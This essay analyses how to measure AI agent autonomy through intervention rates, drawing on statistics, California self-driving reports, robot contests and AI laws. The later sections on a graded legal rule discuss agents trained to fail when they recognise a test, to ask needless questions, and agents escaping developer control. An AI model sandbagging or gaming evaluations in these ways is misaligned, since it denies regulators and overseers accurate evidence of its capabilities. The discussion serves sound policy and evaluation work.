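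There is also some tension between the proposal's view of autonomy and its evaluation method. Feng, McDonald and Zhang treat autonomy as a design decision separate from capability, so a developer can make a very capable agent consult its user before each action. But the assisted evaluation assigns levels by success rate, which depends heavily on capability. A weak agent designed to run alone would fail the first round and drop to a lower level, although its design had not changed. A capable agent that must wait for approval could not finish the first round unless the evaluator removed that requirement.

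For a rule about dangerous capabilities, the evaluator should remove it. Feng, McDonald and Zhang point out that if an L4 agent needs only a simple approval to earn money on its own, its risks are similar to those of an L5 agent that needs none.

### What zero interventions can prove

An evaluator may run an agent many times without anyone having to step in. That does not show that the agent never needs help. Let p be the chance that a run needs an intervention. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing none in n runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest p that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, makes this chance equal to 5 per cent:

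(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call it the rule of three.

| Runs without an intervention | Upper limit on the intervention rate (3/n) | Exact limit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 13.9% |
| 100 | 3% | 2.95% |
| 300 | 1% | 0.99% |

So 20 runs without an intervention are compatible with an agent that needs help about once in seven runs. A single intervention raises the upper limit to roughly 4.7/n, so the evaluator would need about 470 runs instead of 300 to support a limit of 1 per cent. The same rule works for hours if interventions occur independently and at a steady rate. With none in 300 hours, the upper limit is about one per 100 hours.

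The runs have to be independent, and repeated runs of the same task are not. Suppose an evaluator runs 30 tasks ten times each and sees no interventions. If each task either always or never causes trouble, the nine repetitions of each task add no information, and the upper limit is 3/30, or 10 per cent, instead of 3/300, or 1 per cent. METR estimates that measuring a time horizon at 99 per cent reliability would take about 300 highly diverse tasks for each range of task lengths, which agrees with the rule of three. Its original study had only about 170 tasks in total.

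METR adds that the share of broken or wrongly scored tasks must be far below 1 per cent. If 2 per cent of tasks are faulty, a perfect agent scores 98 per cent and appears to miss the target. Missing log entries have the opposite effect and make an agent look more reliable than it is. If staff forget to record one intervention in every 100 runs, the evaluator can't use the log to show that the intervention rate is below 1 per cent.

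A count of zero interventions is also uninformative if nobody could have stepped in. If the researcher goes home and the agent works overnight, the log will show no interventions whether the table is right or wrong. The evaluator then has to count failures too, since the agent may have needed help in each failed run and got none.

For a regulator, the more important use of this formula may be to set an upper limit on a system's success rate when every run has failed. A developer who wants to show that a system can't do a dangerous task alone might report no unaided successes in 20 runs. At 95 per cent confidence, the true success rate could still be almost 14 per cent. Even after 300 failures it could be close to 1 per cent, and at that rate a user who made 1,000 attempts would expect about ten successes.

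### Share of work: Anthropic's estimate

Some organisations measure how much of their work AI does instead of counting how often people step in. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, estimates that the company's model Claude led about 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February.

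"Led" refers to level 4 on a rating scale from *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), a proposal by the research group Epoch AI to list the tasks involved in AI research and track how far AI has automated each one. The scale runs from 0 (AI not used) to 5 (autonomous, with little or no human involvement). At 3, AI "collaborates" by doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At 4, it "leads" by completing most of the task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the output.

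According to IT之家, Anthropic applied the scale by sampling about 15,000 tasks from internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026. It organised them into a hierarchy of 542 nodes, 378 of which were the most specific kinds of task. Claude then investigated how staff carried out these tasks and how much AI contributed, and a separate Claude evaluator assigned the ratings. More than 90 per cent of the work was rated "collaborates" or above, and none was rated fully autonomous.

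AI's share of the work was therefore over 90 per cent, 26 per cent or zero, depending on which rating is used as the threshold. If agents worked six hours for every employee's hour, as Wilmers and colleagues report for the same month, their share of all hours worked was about 86 per cent. A headline figure for the share of work should be reported with its threshold and unit, just as an intervention rate should.

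The rise from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in six months probably reflects a real change. But the share of tasks above a threshold can jump when many cross it at about the same time, even if each has changed only a little. Epoch AI calls its ratings quite subjective. Claude models did both the investigation and the rating, so they could have made the same mistake at both stages.

Nobody can convert the 26 per cent into an intervention rate, because the definition of "leads" covers a task with one correction as well as a task with twenty. The definition also requires a human to approve the output. The figure is better suited to showing how a company's work is changing than to judging whether an agent can work without people.

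Even for that purpose, the fraction of work done by AI can mislead, because the work itself keeps changing. A reader's comment on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objects that this measure ignores how AI changes what work a company does. Suppose staff run 100 experiments a month, and agents then add 300 small ones that nobody would previously have bothered to run. The agents' share of experiments rises from zero to 75 per cent, although the staff still do everything they did before.

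## What self-driving cars and robot contests show about counting interventions

For more than a decade, until 2026, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often a person had to take over. Companies, campaigners and the regulator never agreed on what the numbers meant, even though driving should be an easy case for an intervention rate. It is usually obvious when someone takes the wheel, and miles driven are a natural denominator.

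### What companies had to report

California called a takeover a disengagement. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined this as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver behind the wheel to take control immediately. In a car without a driver, a switch-off counted if the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required it.

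Each year, companies sent the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) a summary of their disengagements. The summary had to give the type of road, the cause in plain language, and whether the technology, the test driver, a remote operator or a passenger had switched off autonomous mode. Companies also reported how many miles each car had driven in that mode each month.

These details are close to what a good intervention log needs. But each company decided for itself which takeovers counted as disengagements, as the trade publication The Robot Report pointed out in its coverage of the 2023 figures. Suppose a cyclist wobbles and the test driver grabs the wheel, though the car might have slowed down by itself. One company could report a disengagement, while another could decide that safety had not required the takeover.

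California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules describes the old requirement as covering "any deactivation of autonomous mode", including routine and precautionary ones, which is broader than what the regulation said. If a test driver switched the system off on schedule to practise a handover, when nothing had failed and safety did not require it, the event fell under the DMV's description but not under the regulation. A company that reported such planned tests out of caution would have looked worse than one that left them out.

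The published rates vary enormously. The table's figures for 2017 come from The Robot Report, those for 2019 from Claims Journal (2020), those for 2020 from Crowe (2021), *Cruise, Waymo lead way in Calif. autonomous vehicle testing*, and those for the two latest years from the campaign group Consumer Watchdog.

| Company | Reporting year | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Mercedes | 2017 | about 1 |
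| Zoox | 2017 | 160 |
| Nissan | 2017 | 208 |
| Cruise | 2019 | 12,221 |
| Waymo | 2019 | 13,219 |
| Cruise | 2020 | 28,520 |
| Waymo | 2020 | 29,945 |
| Nuro | 2024 | 2,044 |
| Nuro | 2025 | 646 |

The latest reports run from December 2024 to November 2025 and cover more than 9 million test miles, according to the California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026). Waymo drove about 3.3 million of those miles, Zoox 1.2 million, and Nuro 157,561.

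### Why the rates were hard to compare

A company could improve its rate by choosing easier roads, because a mile on an empty suburban street counts the same as a mile in a crowded city centre with double-parked vans and cyclists. One company told The Robot Report that it chose its roads because "by doing so we get better faster", so a poor rate could result from a sensible way of developing the technology.

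The rate also depended on how cautious the test drivers were. *Many causes for disengagement from highly automated driving*, from the vehicle inspection company DEKRA, describes a study of the California reports for 2014 to 2019. As the cars covered more miles, the technology switched itself off less often, but drivers took over slightly more often. DEKRA's Thomas Wagner suggests that the drivers may have lost confidence in the technology or come to understand its limits better. Experienced users of Claude Code likewise interrupted the agent more often than beginners. A company could also have improved its rate by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over, which would have made testing more dangerous.

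The rate left out many miles, because companies did not have to report disengagements on private roads, in other states, in simulation or under a deployment permit. A company needs that permit to offer its cars to the public, so the rate excluded the cars that companies considered ready for use. In the year to November 2024, about 12 per cent of the 4.5 million test miles were fully driverless, according to the California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025). Those miles had no test driver to take the wheel, so a low count of takeovers would not mean the same as it does when a test driver is in the car.

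Nuro's takeovers per mile roughly tripled in a year, from 103 in 210,544 miles to 244 in 157,561. With counts this large, chance is a very unlikely explanation. But the software may have become worse, the roads harder or the drivers more careful, and the totals don't show which. Consumer Watchdog took the figures as a bad sign for a new robotaxi venture involving Uber and Lucid, which may be right, but the rate alone can't establish it.

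Claims Journal reported in 2020 that the companies had questioned the value of the data for years, even when Waymo and Cruise were doing well on it. The DMV also warned that it had not designed the reports for comparing companies. Consumer Watchdog defended them as "a window into the state of self-driving technology" and used the 2017 reports to argue that the cars still needed a human driver.

Readers could probably use the reports to tell a car that needed constant help from one that seldom did, but not to rank the leading companies. Mercedes had a takeover about every mile in 2017 and Nissan one every 208 miles, and routes and cautious drivers are unlikely to account for all of a 200-fold difference. The gap between Waymo and Cruise in 2019 was only 8 per cent, and a few borderline reporting decisions could have reversed their order.

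### What California counts instead

The California DMV opened its proposed new rules to public comment in April 2025, revised them twice and announced their adoption on 28 April 2026 in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). It said it ended disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It thought the counts partly reflected companies' operational decisions and cautious safety practices rather than how well the cars performed. Some commenters also wanted to spare companies the work of reporting routine takeovers.

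The replacement uses the term "dynamic driving task", which means everything a driver does in real time, such as steering, braking, watching the road and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination. A takeover now goes in the report only if the test driver was responding to a malfunction or degradation that kept the automated system from reliably doing its part of this task. The table lists this measure with the others the DMV announced in February 2026.

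| Measure | What companies report | Whose judgment affects the count |
|---|---|---|
| System failures | Takeovers in response to a malfunction | The test driver's and the company's |
| Immobilisations | Driverless cars that become immobilised | Partly the company's |
| Hard braking | Braking harder than 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more | Nobody's, once the thresholds are set |
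| Notices of noncompliance | Notices from police about alleged traffic violations | The police officer's |
| Crashes | Collisions, in line with federal reporting rules | Mainly the company's |
| Miles travelled | Distance in testing and in deployment | Nobody's |

Counting hard braking is the clearest improvement on counting interventions, because sensors can record it the same way in every company's cars, no matter how nervous the test driver is. But the count also includes times when braking hard was right, such as for a child in the road.

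The new failure measure may leave out some of the help a car needs. Suppose every sensor and program is working, but the car misjudges a gap in traffic and the driver takes over. The old rule counted this takeover because safety required it. Under the new one, the company has to decide whether a bad judgment by working software is a malfunction. The definition includes "degraded" performance, so the DMV could insist that it is, but a company could argue that it isn't.

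The DMV's reasons are about safety, but a measure that is poor evidence of safety can still give some evidence of autonomy. A precautionary takeover on a quiet road may not have prevented an accident, but a person still drove the next stretch instead of the car.

### Remote assistance: advice without steering

A car with nobody inside can still get help from a person. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane and the car can't determine whether to wait. It stops and requests help from a distant office, where an employee tells it to pass on the left. The car then checks for traffic and steers around the van. This is remote assistance, which AutoVision News' *AVSC Best Practice Defines Differences Between Remote Assistance & Remote Driving* describes as getting advice from a person before the car proceeds on its own.

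If the employee had steered the car around the van, that would have been remote driving. The difference affects the car's level under J3016, a standard from the engineering association SAE International that sorts driving automation into levels from 0 to 5. At Level 3, the system drives but a person must be ready to take over. At Level 4, the system also handles its own failures, within stated conditions such as a particular city. In a similar example in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021), a driverless car is at Level 3 if it needs a remote driver to carry out a passing manoeuvre and at Level 4 if it needs only instructions.

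California now uses almost the same distinction. In the California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), a remote driver brakes, steers, accelerates or changes gear in real time. A remote assistant gives information or advice when the car meets a situation it can't manage, so that the trip can continue, and may give the car new goals or tasks. The DMV first drafted different definitions but aligned them with J3016 after the industry objected.

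A car that gets such advice still counts as automated because it keeps performing the whole dynamic driving task. It monitors traffic while the employee thinks about the van, and it controls its own speed and steering after the reply. According to AVSC (2023), an industry safety consortium, the system is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", usually a safe stop, when a situation exceeds the car's abilities. An unanswered request may therefore delay the passengers, but it should not cause a crash. If a remote driver were steering the car instead, losing the connection halfway through a turn would be a much more urgent problem.

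In the terms used for AI agents, however, "pass on the left" is a hint, because it tells the car how to solve its problem. California's definition of the dynamic driving task also includes planning manoeuvres, so the employee seems to do part of a task the car is supposed to perform in full. The definitions are consistent only if the employee proposes the manoeuvre and the car decides whether and when it is safe.

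A United Nations working group had trouble with the same boundary and could not agree on definitions of "remote intervention" and "remote interaction". A proposal summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would treat the two terms as equivalent, with both covering cases where a system needs support with tactical functions but still performs the entire driving task.

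The SAE level does not depend on how often a car requests remote help. A car that requests it once a month and one that requests it at every junction can both be at Level 4, although the second would be useless without its staff. The measures in the DMV's February 2026 announcement also do not include the number of requests for remote assistance. A company could therefore report no takeovers while its employees answered thousands of requests, and the public data would not show it.

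The new rules instead address the quality of the help, setting licensing, training and permit requirements for remote staff. AVSC (2026) also published guidance in August on training and assessing remote assistants. These requirements make sense for safety, since a careless reply could send a car the wrong way. But to find out how much the car depends on people, an evaluator would need the number of questions per mile and the share of trips the car could have finished without an answer.

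### The DARPA Robotics Challenge: ten minutes for a reset

Contest organisers often let people help but penalise the team for it. The DARPA Robotics Challenge, run by the US military's research agency, tested robots on tasks such as getting out of a vehicle and opening a door. In the June 2015 finals, 23 teams attempted eight tasks within an hour, according to NDIA, a defence industry association.

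If a robot fell and couldn't get up, its team could ask for a reset. Team members then moved the robot back to the start of the task, and it had to begin again with a ten-minute penalty. According to New Atlas, this simulated a second robot going in to replace the first. The penalty therefore roughly represented the time rescuers would lose in a real disaster by sending in another robot.

The winning robot, from the Korean university KAIST, took nearly 45 minutes to complete the eight tasks, according to Popular Science's *The DARPA Robotics Challenge Was A Bust*. One reset would have brought that to almost 55 minutes, plus the time to repeat the task. A second reset would have put it over the time limit.

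The penalty covered only physical help. In *No Falls, No Resets*, Atkeson, Babu and colleagues report that their team scored 14 of 16 possible points over two days without a fall or a reset. Their software detected when the robot was heading for a serious failure and stopped it so that a human supervisor could step in remotely. "No resets" therefore meant only that nobody had to touch the robot. Remote help could also hurt performance, as the top six teams all reported major operator errors that led to a fall, a reset, a long delay or a failed task.

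Equipment also helped the robots. At the 2013 trials, they had safety tethers, power cords and network cables. Robohub's *DARPA announces new challenges, teams, and research goals for the DRC's finale* (2014) reports that DARPA removed all three for the finals. A tether that keeps a robot from falling removes the need for an intervention, so counting interventions would have made the tethered robots look more independent.

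A small student contest shows how a penalty can create a loophole. Under Minnesota State University, Mankato's *Human Intervention* rule, a team loses three points for each step of its machine in which anyone helps during a run. But if the team restarts the run, its earlier interventions no longer count. A team that has needed help in four steps can therefore erase a 12-point penalty by starting again. Unless restarts are also penalized, the score measures only the machine's last attempt and omits the help it needed before that.

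### The Beijing half-marathon: 20 per cent for remote control

The Beijing humanoid robot half-marathon penalises remote control by a percentage of the robot's time instead of a fixed amount. More than 100 teams entered the race on 19 April 2026, in either an autonomous or a remote-controlled category, and the organisers ranked them together. According to Beijing Municipal Government's *Who is Winner?* (2026), they multiplied a remote-controlled robot's time by 1.2, so 60 minutes became 72. A judge in a golf cart followed each robot and recorded violations, battery changes and penalty times.

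Li (2026) reports for the Chinese news site Huanqiu that the rules for the autonomous category allowed people to intervene in only four kinds of situation. According to Sun's *2026北京亦庄人形机器人半程马拉松将实现人机共跑*, the organisers had also announced that remote operators must stay in their vehicles unless they had to get out.

A remote-controlled robot made by the phone company Honor finished the Beijing half marathon first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, as PBS's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half marathon defeating the human world record* reports. An autonomous Honor robot called Lightning took 50:26 but won, because the multiplier for remote-controlled robots raised the other robot's time to about 57:59 before any penalties.

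| | Actual time | Multiplier | Time for ranking, before penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote-controlled Honor robot | 48:19 | 1.2 | 57:59 |
| Lightning (autonomous) | 50:26 | 1.0 | 50:26 |

Lightning was about 4.4 per cent slower than the remote-controlled robot, so it would have won with any multiplier above roughly 1.044 on that robot's time. Under the actual multiplier of 1.2, the remote-controlled robot would have needed to finish in about 42 minutes to beat Lightning. The organisers chose 1.2 to encourage autonomy and did not base it on a measurement of how much an operator helps. Anyone who thinks the penalty is too large can recalculate the ranking, but only because the actual times are public.

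A percentage penalty also adds more time for slow robots than for fast ones. Remote control adds 10 minutes to a 50-minute run and 32 minutes to a run of 2 hours 40 minutes, the winning time in 2025. A fixed penalty like DARPA's would be the same for both. Neither is obviously fairer, but the operator of a slow robot has more time to help, which is an argument for the percentage.

Lightning finished the race with human help after it hit a barricade in the final sprint and fell. Yang (2026), in *Honor robots claim top 3 spots at Beijing half marathon*, reports that it completed the race "after adjustments by staff", and Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) says that handlers set it upright. Someone who saw only the published time of 50:26 would assume that the robot had run the whole distance alone.

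The meaning of "autonomous" was also narrow. Support crews followed the robots along a course that the teams had mapped and rehearsed. Alan Fern, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, told Scientific American that running the course without a pilot met the definition of autonomy for that task, and compared it to an early self-driving car that could only keep to its lane. Rodney Brooks, a co-founder of the robot maker iRobot, was more critical and asked how many support people and vehicles each robot had needed. Fern's position seems right for a race with a stated course, provided that nobody takes the result as evidence of how the robots would perform in a crowded market.

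The multiplier may have changed how teams built their robots. China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026) reports that in 2025 operators guided most of the robots throughout the race and only six teams finished. In 2026, close to 40 per cent of the robots ran autonomously, which Zhou (2026), in *Letter from China*, attributes to the multiplier. But the technology had also improved a great deal. The model that won in 2025 cut its time from 2 hours 40 minutes to 1 hour 15 minutes, so more teams might have tried autonomous running even without the multiplier.

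### What carries over to software agents

The California reports recorded who initiated each takeover, which is as useful to know about software agents as about cars. Software can also record rough equivalents of hard braking, such as an agent deleting a file it did not create or having to undo a change to a live database. These events need interpretation too, but the count doesn't depend on how nervous the supervisor is.

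The SAE distinction between advice and control is much less useful for software agents, because the content of the advice matters more for them than who carries out the steps. In driving, most of the skill lies in steering, braking and watching the road, and the car keeps doing that after somebody tells it to pass on the left. In the data analysis, typing the code may be the easy part. By analogy with J3016, the researcher's remark about regional weighting would count only as assistance because the agent still carries out every step, even if it would have got the table wrong without the remark.

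The idea of a safe stop applies to only some agent tasks. An agent does no harm by waiting for a reply about the survey year, but one that stops halfway through moving a hospital's records to a new system could leave staff unable to use either system. Evaluators would have to test whether the agent can stop safely at the points where it is likely to need help.

Contest penalties are easiest to copy where every agent does the same tasks and the penalty can be expressed in the score's own unit, such as minutes. On a benchmark with only passes and failures, the evaluator would have to decide how many passes to deduct for a hint, which is even more arbitrary than a multiplier of 1.2. With software, however, an evaluator can replay a run without the hint, whereas a road test can't recreate the same traffic to see what the car would have done without the driver's intervention.

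The biggest difference is the unit of measurement. Miles can vary in difficulty, but they are all the same length and a fleet can drive millions of them in a year, whereas an agent's tasks differ in kind. Suppose an agent needs help with 2 of 100 simple bug fixes and 5 of 10 data analyses, or 6.4 per cent of its tasks. The next year it needs help with 20 of 1,000 bug fixes and 5 of 10 analyses. The overall rate falls to 2.5 per cent, although the agent is no better at either kind of work.

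This is the same problem as choosing easier roads, but it can be much larger, because the agent's two rates differ by a factor of 25. An evaluator can avoid it by reporting each kind of task separately, but each figure is then less certain because it comes from fewer runs. If the agent needs help in 5 of 10 analyses, for example, the true rate could be anywhere from about 19 to 81 per cent.

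## Using an intervention rate as a graded legal criterion

Under a graded criterion, a developer's duties would rise in steps with a measured quantity, such as the share of tasks its agent completes with little human help. The EU AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all refer to human involvement, but none quantifies it.

### How current laws refer to human involvement

The EU AI Act applies to systems "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) interpret this phrase using a recital of the Act, which mentions "some degree of independence of actions from human involvement". The Commission says this excludes only systems that people operate entirely by hand. A system qualifies if a person has to supply the input but does not exactly specify the output. Both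 a chatbot that answers one question and an agent that reproduces an economics paper overnight therefore qualify.

The Commission also advises providers to consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight, but gives no scale for measuring that level. Its guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice could interpret the definition differently.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) refers to human involvement in its definition of catastrophic risk. It defines the term as a foreseeable and material risk that an advanced model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded its developer's or user's control, or acted "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"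 in carrying out a cyberattack or something that would be a crime such as murder or theft if a person did it.

SB 53 sets exact thresholds for casualties, damage, the computing power used in training and the developer's revenue. But it does not define "meaningful", a word that UK data protection law also leaves open. If an agent attacked a power company's network while its operator clicked "allow" on several hundred commands without reading them, the state could argue that nobody meaningfully oversaw the attack, and the developer could point to the approvals.

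The amended RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), has the same wording as California's law, which New York reached in stages. An earlier bill published by the Senate covered a model that "acts with limited human intervention", while the Senate's text of the law as first signed has "no meaningful human intervention". The governor signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

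These changes probably affect which incidents the law covers, as two hypothetical thefts by an agent show.

| Version of the RAISE Act | Wording | The agent got one useful hint | Someone watched closely but did nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier bill | "limited human intervention" | Probably covered | Probably covered |
| As first signed | "no meaningful human intervention" | Probably not covered | Probably covered |
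| As amended | "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision" | Probably not covered | Probably not covered |

New York also dropped a provision about unrequested behaviour. An earlier New York State Senate text counted a model "autonomously engaging in behavior" that no user had requested as a safety incident if it gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm. The amended list of incidents includes loss of control of a model, but only if somebody dies or is injured.

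Congress could still set a numerical threshold for human involvement, but published accounts of two proposals mention none. Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 (*Congress moves at tech pace*). The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as requiring independent audits and transparency reports from large developers. In September, Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported on a Senate draft that would create a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. The bills' detailed definitions could contain a threshold that these accounts omit.

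The two state laws already allow a graded criterion. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and both laws allow these thresholds to be "multiple-tiered". A developer could therefore adopt a graded rule on human help without new legislation, and it would then have to comply with its own framework. But the developer would choose the thresholds, and would have little reason to choose strict ones.

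### An illustrative graded rule

The rule below is an illustration of what a legislature would have to decide. It comes from no bill, and its numbers are arbitrary.

Suppose the legislature wants to restrict agents that can break into computer networks. The regulator commissions 300 different network break-in tasks and keeps them secret so developers can't train agents on them. If the law also covers another kind of work, such as moving money between accounts, the regulator needs a second set of tasks and a separate score.

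Each task comes with an answer sheet and a short list of hints. The answer sheet contains facts that only a user would know, such as which network to test, and the agent can get any of them by asking. Hints are given in the same order to every agent. Software approves every action at every gate. Staff restart the agent only after a crash that meets conditions set before the test. Nobody writes code for the agent or chooses among its outputs.

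The regulator also needs a score. An obvious candidate is the plain intervention rate, and Lassiter and Bent give this version of it for N tasks:

intervention rate = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_N) / N

where h is 1 for a task in which a supervisor had to step in and 0 for any other task. Manual approvals count as stepping in. For the two agents compared earlier, this rate is 40 per cent for Agent A and 80 per cent for Agent B, including their failed tasks. A law that restricted agents with low intervention rates would therefore restrict A before B, even if B's supervisor had only clicked "allow".

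The illustrative rule instead uses the success rate with at most k hints:

U(k) = reference tasks completed with at most k hints each / all reference tasks

This is the same as TCR@k, except that only hints count as interventions. The evaluator enforces the limit during the run, so each value of k needs its own round of 300 runs.

Because any score from a limited number of tasks is uncertain, the law has to specify who bears the uncertainty. In this rule it is the developer, since the regulator uses the upper end of a one-sided 95 per cent confidence interval instead of the score itself. For x successes in n tasks, the upper limit is the true success rate p at which an agent would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing so badly:

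P(x or fewer successes in n tasks, given p) = 0.05

If the agent never succeeds, this becomes (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, the equation behind the rule of three. The upper limit determines the agent's band, and each band carries all the duties of the bands below it plus one more.

| Band | Upper limit on U(k) | Added duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 25% | Publish the test result |
| 2 | Above 25%, up to 50% | Register the agent and keep intervention logs |
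| 3 | Above 50%, up to 75% | Get an independent safety assessment before release |
| 4 | Above 75% | Get the regulator's approval before release |

The developer has to retest the agent after changing its model, tools or software. It also has to retest every year, because users may find better ways to run the agent after its release. Each retest uses new tasks.

The regulator pools all tests of the same version so that a developer cannot retest an unchanged agent and keep only the best result. If an agent's true success rate is just over 25 per cent, a single test has about a 5 per cent chance of putting it in Band 1 by luck. If the developer could keep the best of five tests, that chance would rise to about 23 per cent (1 − 0.95⁵).

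### The two agents under the rule

Suppose Agents A and B take the full 300-task test and each matches its success rate on the ten tasks. Assume for now that the only help they received was hints.

| Hints allowed per task | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| k = 0 | 60% (upper limit 65%), Band 3 | 20% (upper limit 24%), Band 1 |
| k = 1 | 60% (upper limit 65%), Band 3 | 90% (upper limit 93%), Band 4 |
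| k = 5 | 70% (upper limit 74%), Band 3 | 90% (upper limit 93%), Band 4 |

If the law allows no hints (k = 0), B's developer only has to publish the result, but if it allows one per task (k = 1), the developer needs the regulator's approval before release. A is in Band 3 either way, so it is more restricted than B at k = 0 and less restricted at k = 1.

Grading agents by the number of hints they need to reach a fixed success rate does not avoid the problem, because the ranking depends on the rate chosen. If the required rate is 50 per cent, A needs no hints and B needs one, so A counts as more autonomous. If it is 80 per cent, B still needs one but A falls short even with five, so B counts as more autonomous.

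The right k depends on whether anyone is likely to be helping the agent when it does harm. An agent that has escaped its developer's control will probably have no one helping it, so k = 0 makes sense for that threat. A criminal using an agent to break into a bank would willingly give it a hint, so k should be at least 1 there. A score at k = 0 with automatic approval also reasonably measures action without "meaningful" human involvement, since a click by software involves no judgment.

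How B's interventions are classified matters as much as k, because if they were all bare approvals, B would be in Band 4 without a single hint. A legislature that set k but left "hint" undefined would therefore settle very little.

The number of tasks also affects the band. With only the original ten tasks and k = 0, the upper limits would be 85 per cent for A and 51 per cent for B. A would move up from Band 3 to Band 4, and B from Band 1 to Band 3, even though their scores had not changed. This gives developers a reason to pay for a full test, but it could be hard on small companies if they had to fund it themselves.

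### Developers who want their agents to look dependent

The biggest difficulty is that restricting autonomous agents reverses the usual incentive. Car makers that reported disengagements wanted their cars to seem to need little help, and most companies that enter agents in benchmarks want the same for their agents. But a developer that would need approval before releasing an autonomous agent benefits if the agent seems to need human help.

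The easiest way to make an agent seem dependent is to require human approval for its actions. In the data-analysis example, a developer could make the agent ask permission before each of its 190 steps. The intervention count would rise from 8 to almost 200 without any change in what the agent can do. The agent's level of action autonomy under the OECD's classification, which Lassiter and Bent reproduce, would also change. An agent that acts entirely on its own has "high-action autonomy", while one that proceeds only after a person approves has "low-action autonomy". These levels accurately describe how an agent operates, but a developer can move an agent from high to low by adding a confirmation button.

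A rule meant to restrict capable agents therefore has to measure how much help an agent needs rather than how much it gets. The table shows how well the illustrative rule would do this.

| What the developer does | Effect on a plain intervention rate | Effect on U(k) |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a confirmation before every action | Rises | None, because software approves everything |
| Makes the agent ask which method to use | Rises | Little, if the evaluator replies "use your own judgment" and the agent continues |
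| Trains the agent to ask for facts it could look up | Rises | Little, if the agent looks them up when the evaluator gives the same reply |
| Trains the agent to stop until it gets a hint | Rises | Falls at k = 0, although the agent may not need the hint |
| Trains the agent to fail when it recognises a test | May not change | Falls at every k |

Automatic approval handles the first case almost completely, provided the evaluator has a safe environment. The software will also approve dangerous commands, and the reference tasks consist of breaking into networks, so the evaluator has to run them on isolated computers. Some gates require more than approval. For example, the L4 agents in Feng, McDonald and Zhang's scheme can stop to ask for a password, so the answer sheet has to include any passwords a real user would supply.

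If the regulator or an outside evaluator runs the test, the developer can't choose easy or hard tasks, leave out runs or label an approval as a hint. The evaluator also needs permission to change the agent's instructions, remove its gates and possibly retrain it a little, because testing only the finished product shows how the developer has set up the agent and may reveal little about what the agent could do with modest changes.

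Neither state law seems to guarantee this much. A large developer in California or New York must disclose how far outside evaluators took part in its risk assessments, but it could apparently report that none did. Both laws prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that are reasonable and made in good faith. The prohibition might cover a developer that cites the agent's gates as evidence of dependence while knowing the gates are unnecessary.

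Even an independent evaluator may not detect an agent that its developer has trained to underperform. A success proves that the agent could do the task under the test conditions, but a failure may mean it couldn't or that it held back. The confidence interval accounts only for chance, not for deliberate underperformance, so a place in Band 1 is weaker evidence than a place in Band 4.

*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) supports a legal requirement for independent monitors within AI companies. If the monitors could read training records, they might find out that a developer had rewarded its agent for asking needless questions, whereas an outside evaluator would see only the questions.

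### The case for a single pass/fail line

A pass/fail rule would have one threshold, such as an upper limit of 25 per cent, with no duties below it and all of them above it. Companies could tell more easily which rules apply to them. SB 53 already uses single thresholds for computing power and revenue, which a company can check from its own records. A success rate will never be that easy to check, but one threshold is still easier to understand than three.

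A single line would also take less testing to enforce than three, because fewer agents would be close to it. Agents close to a line need the most testing. One that succeeds in 20 per cent of tasks has to attempt more than 200 before its upper limit falls below 25 per cent. An agent that fails its first 11 tasks already has an upper limit of about 24 per cent, so the evaluator can stop there.

More lines also lead to more disputes. In the illustration, B completed 60 of 300 tasks with no hints and was in Band 1. If it had completed 63, its upper limit would have been just over 25 per cent, and it would have been in Band 2. A developer in that position has good reason to challenge the scoring of three tasks. The developer of an agent that completes 60 per cent would have nothing to dispute under a single line at 25 per cent, but under the graded rule it might spend months arguing over whether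 the agent belongs in Band 3 or Band 4.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang object to binary results for a different reason. They note that the safety frameworks of Anthropic and Google DeepMind used the ability to complete certain multi-step tasks autonomously as a risk threshold. Such a framework could treat an agent at L5 on their autonomy scale as a serious risk if it earns money on its own, but overlook an L4 agent that needs one simple approval to do the same.

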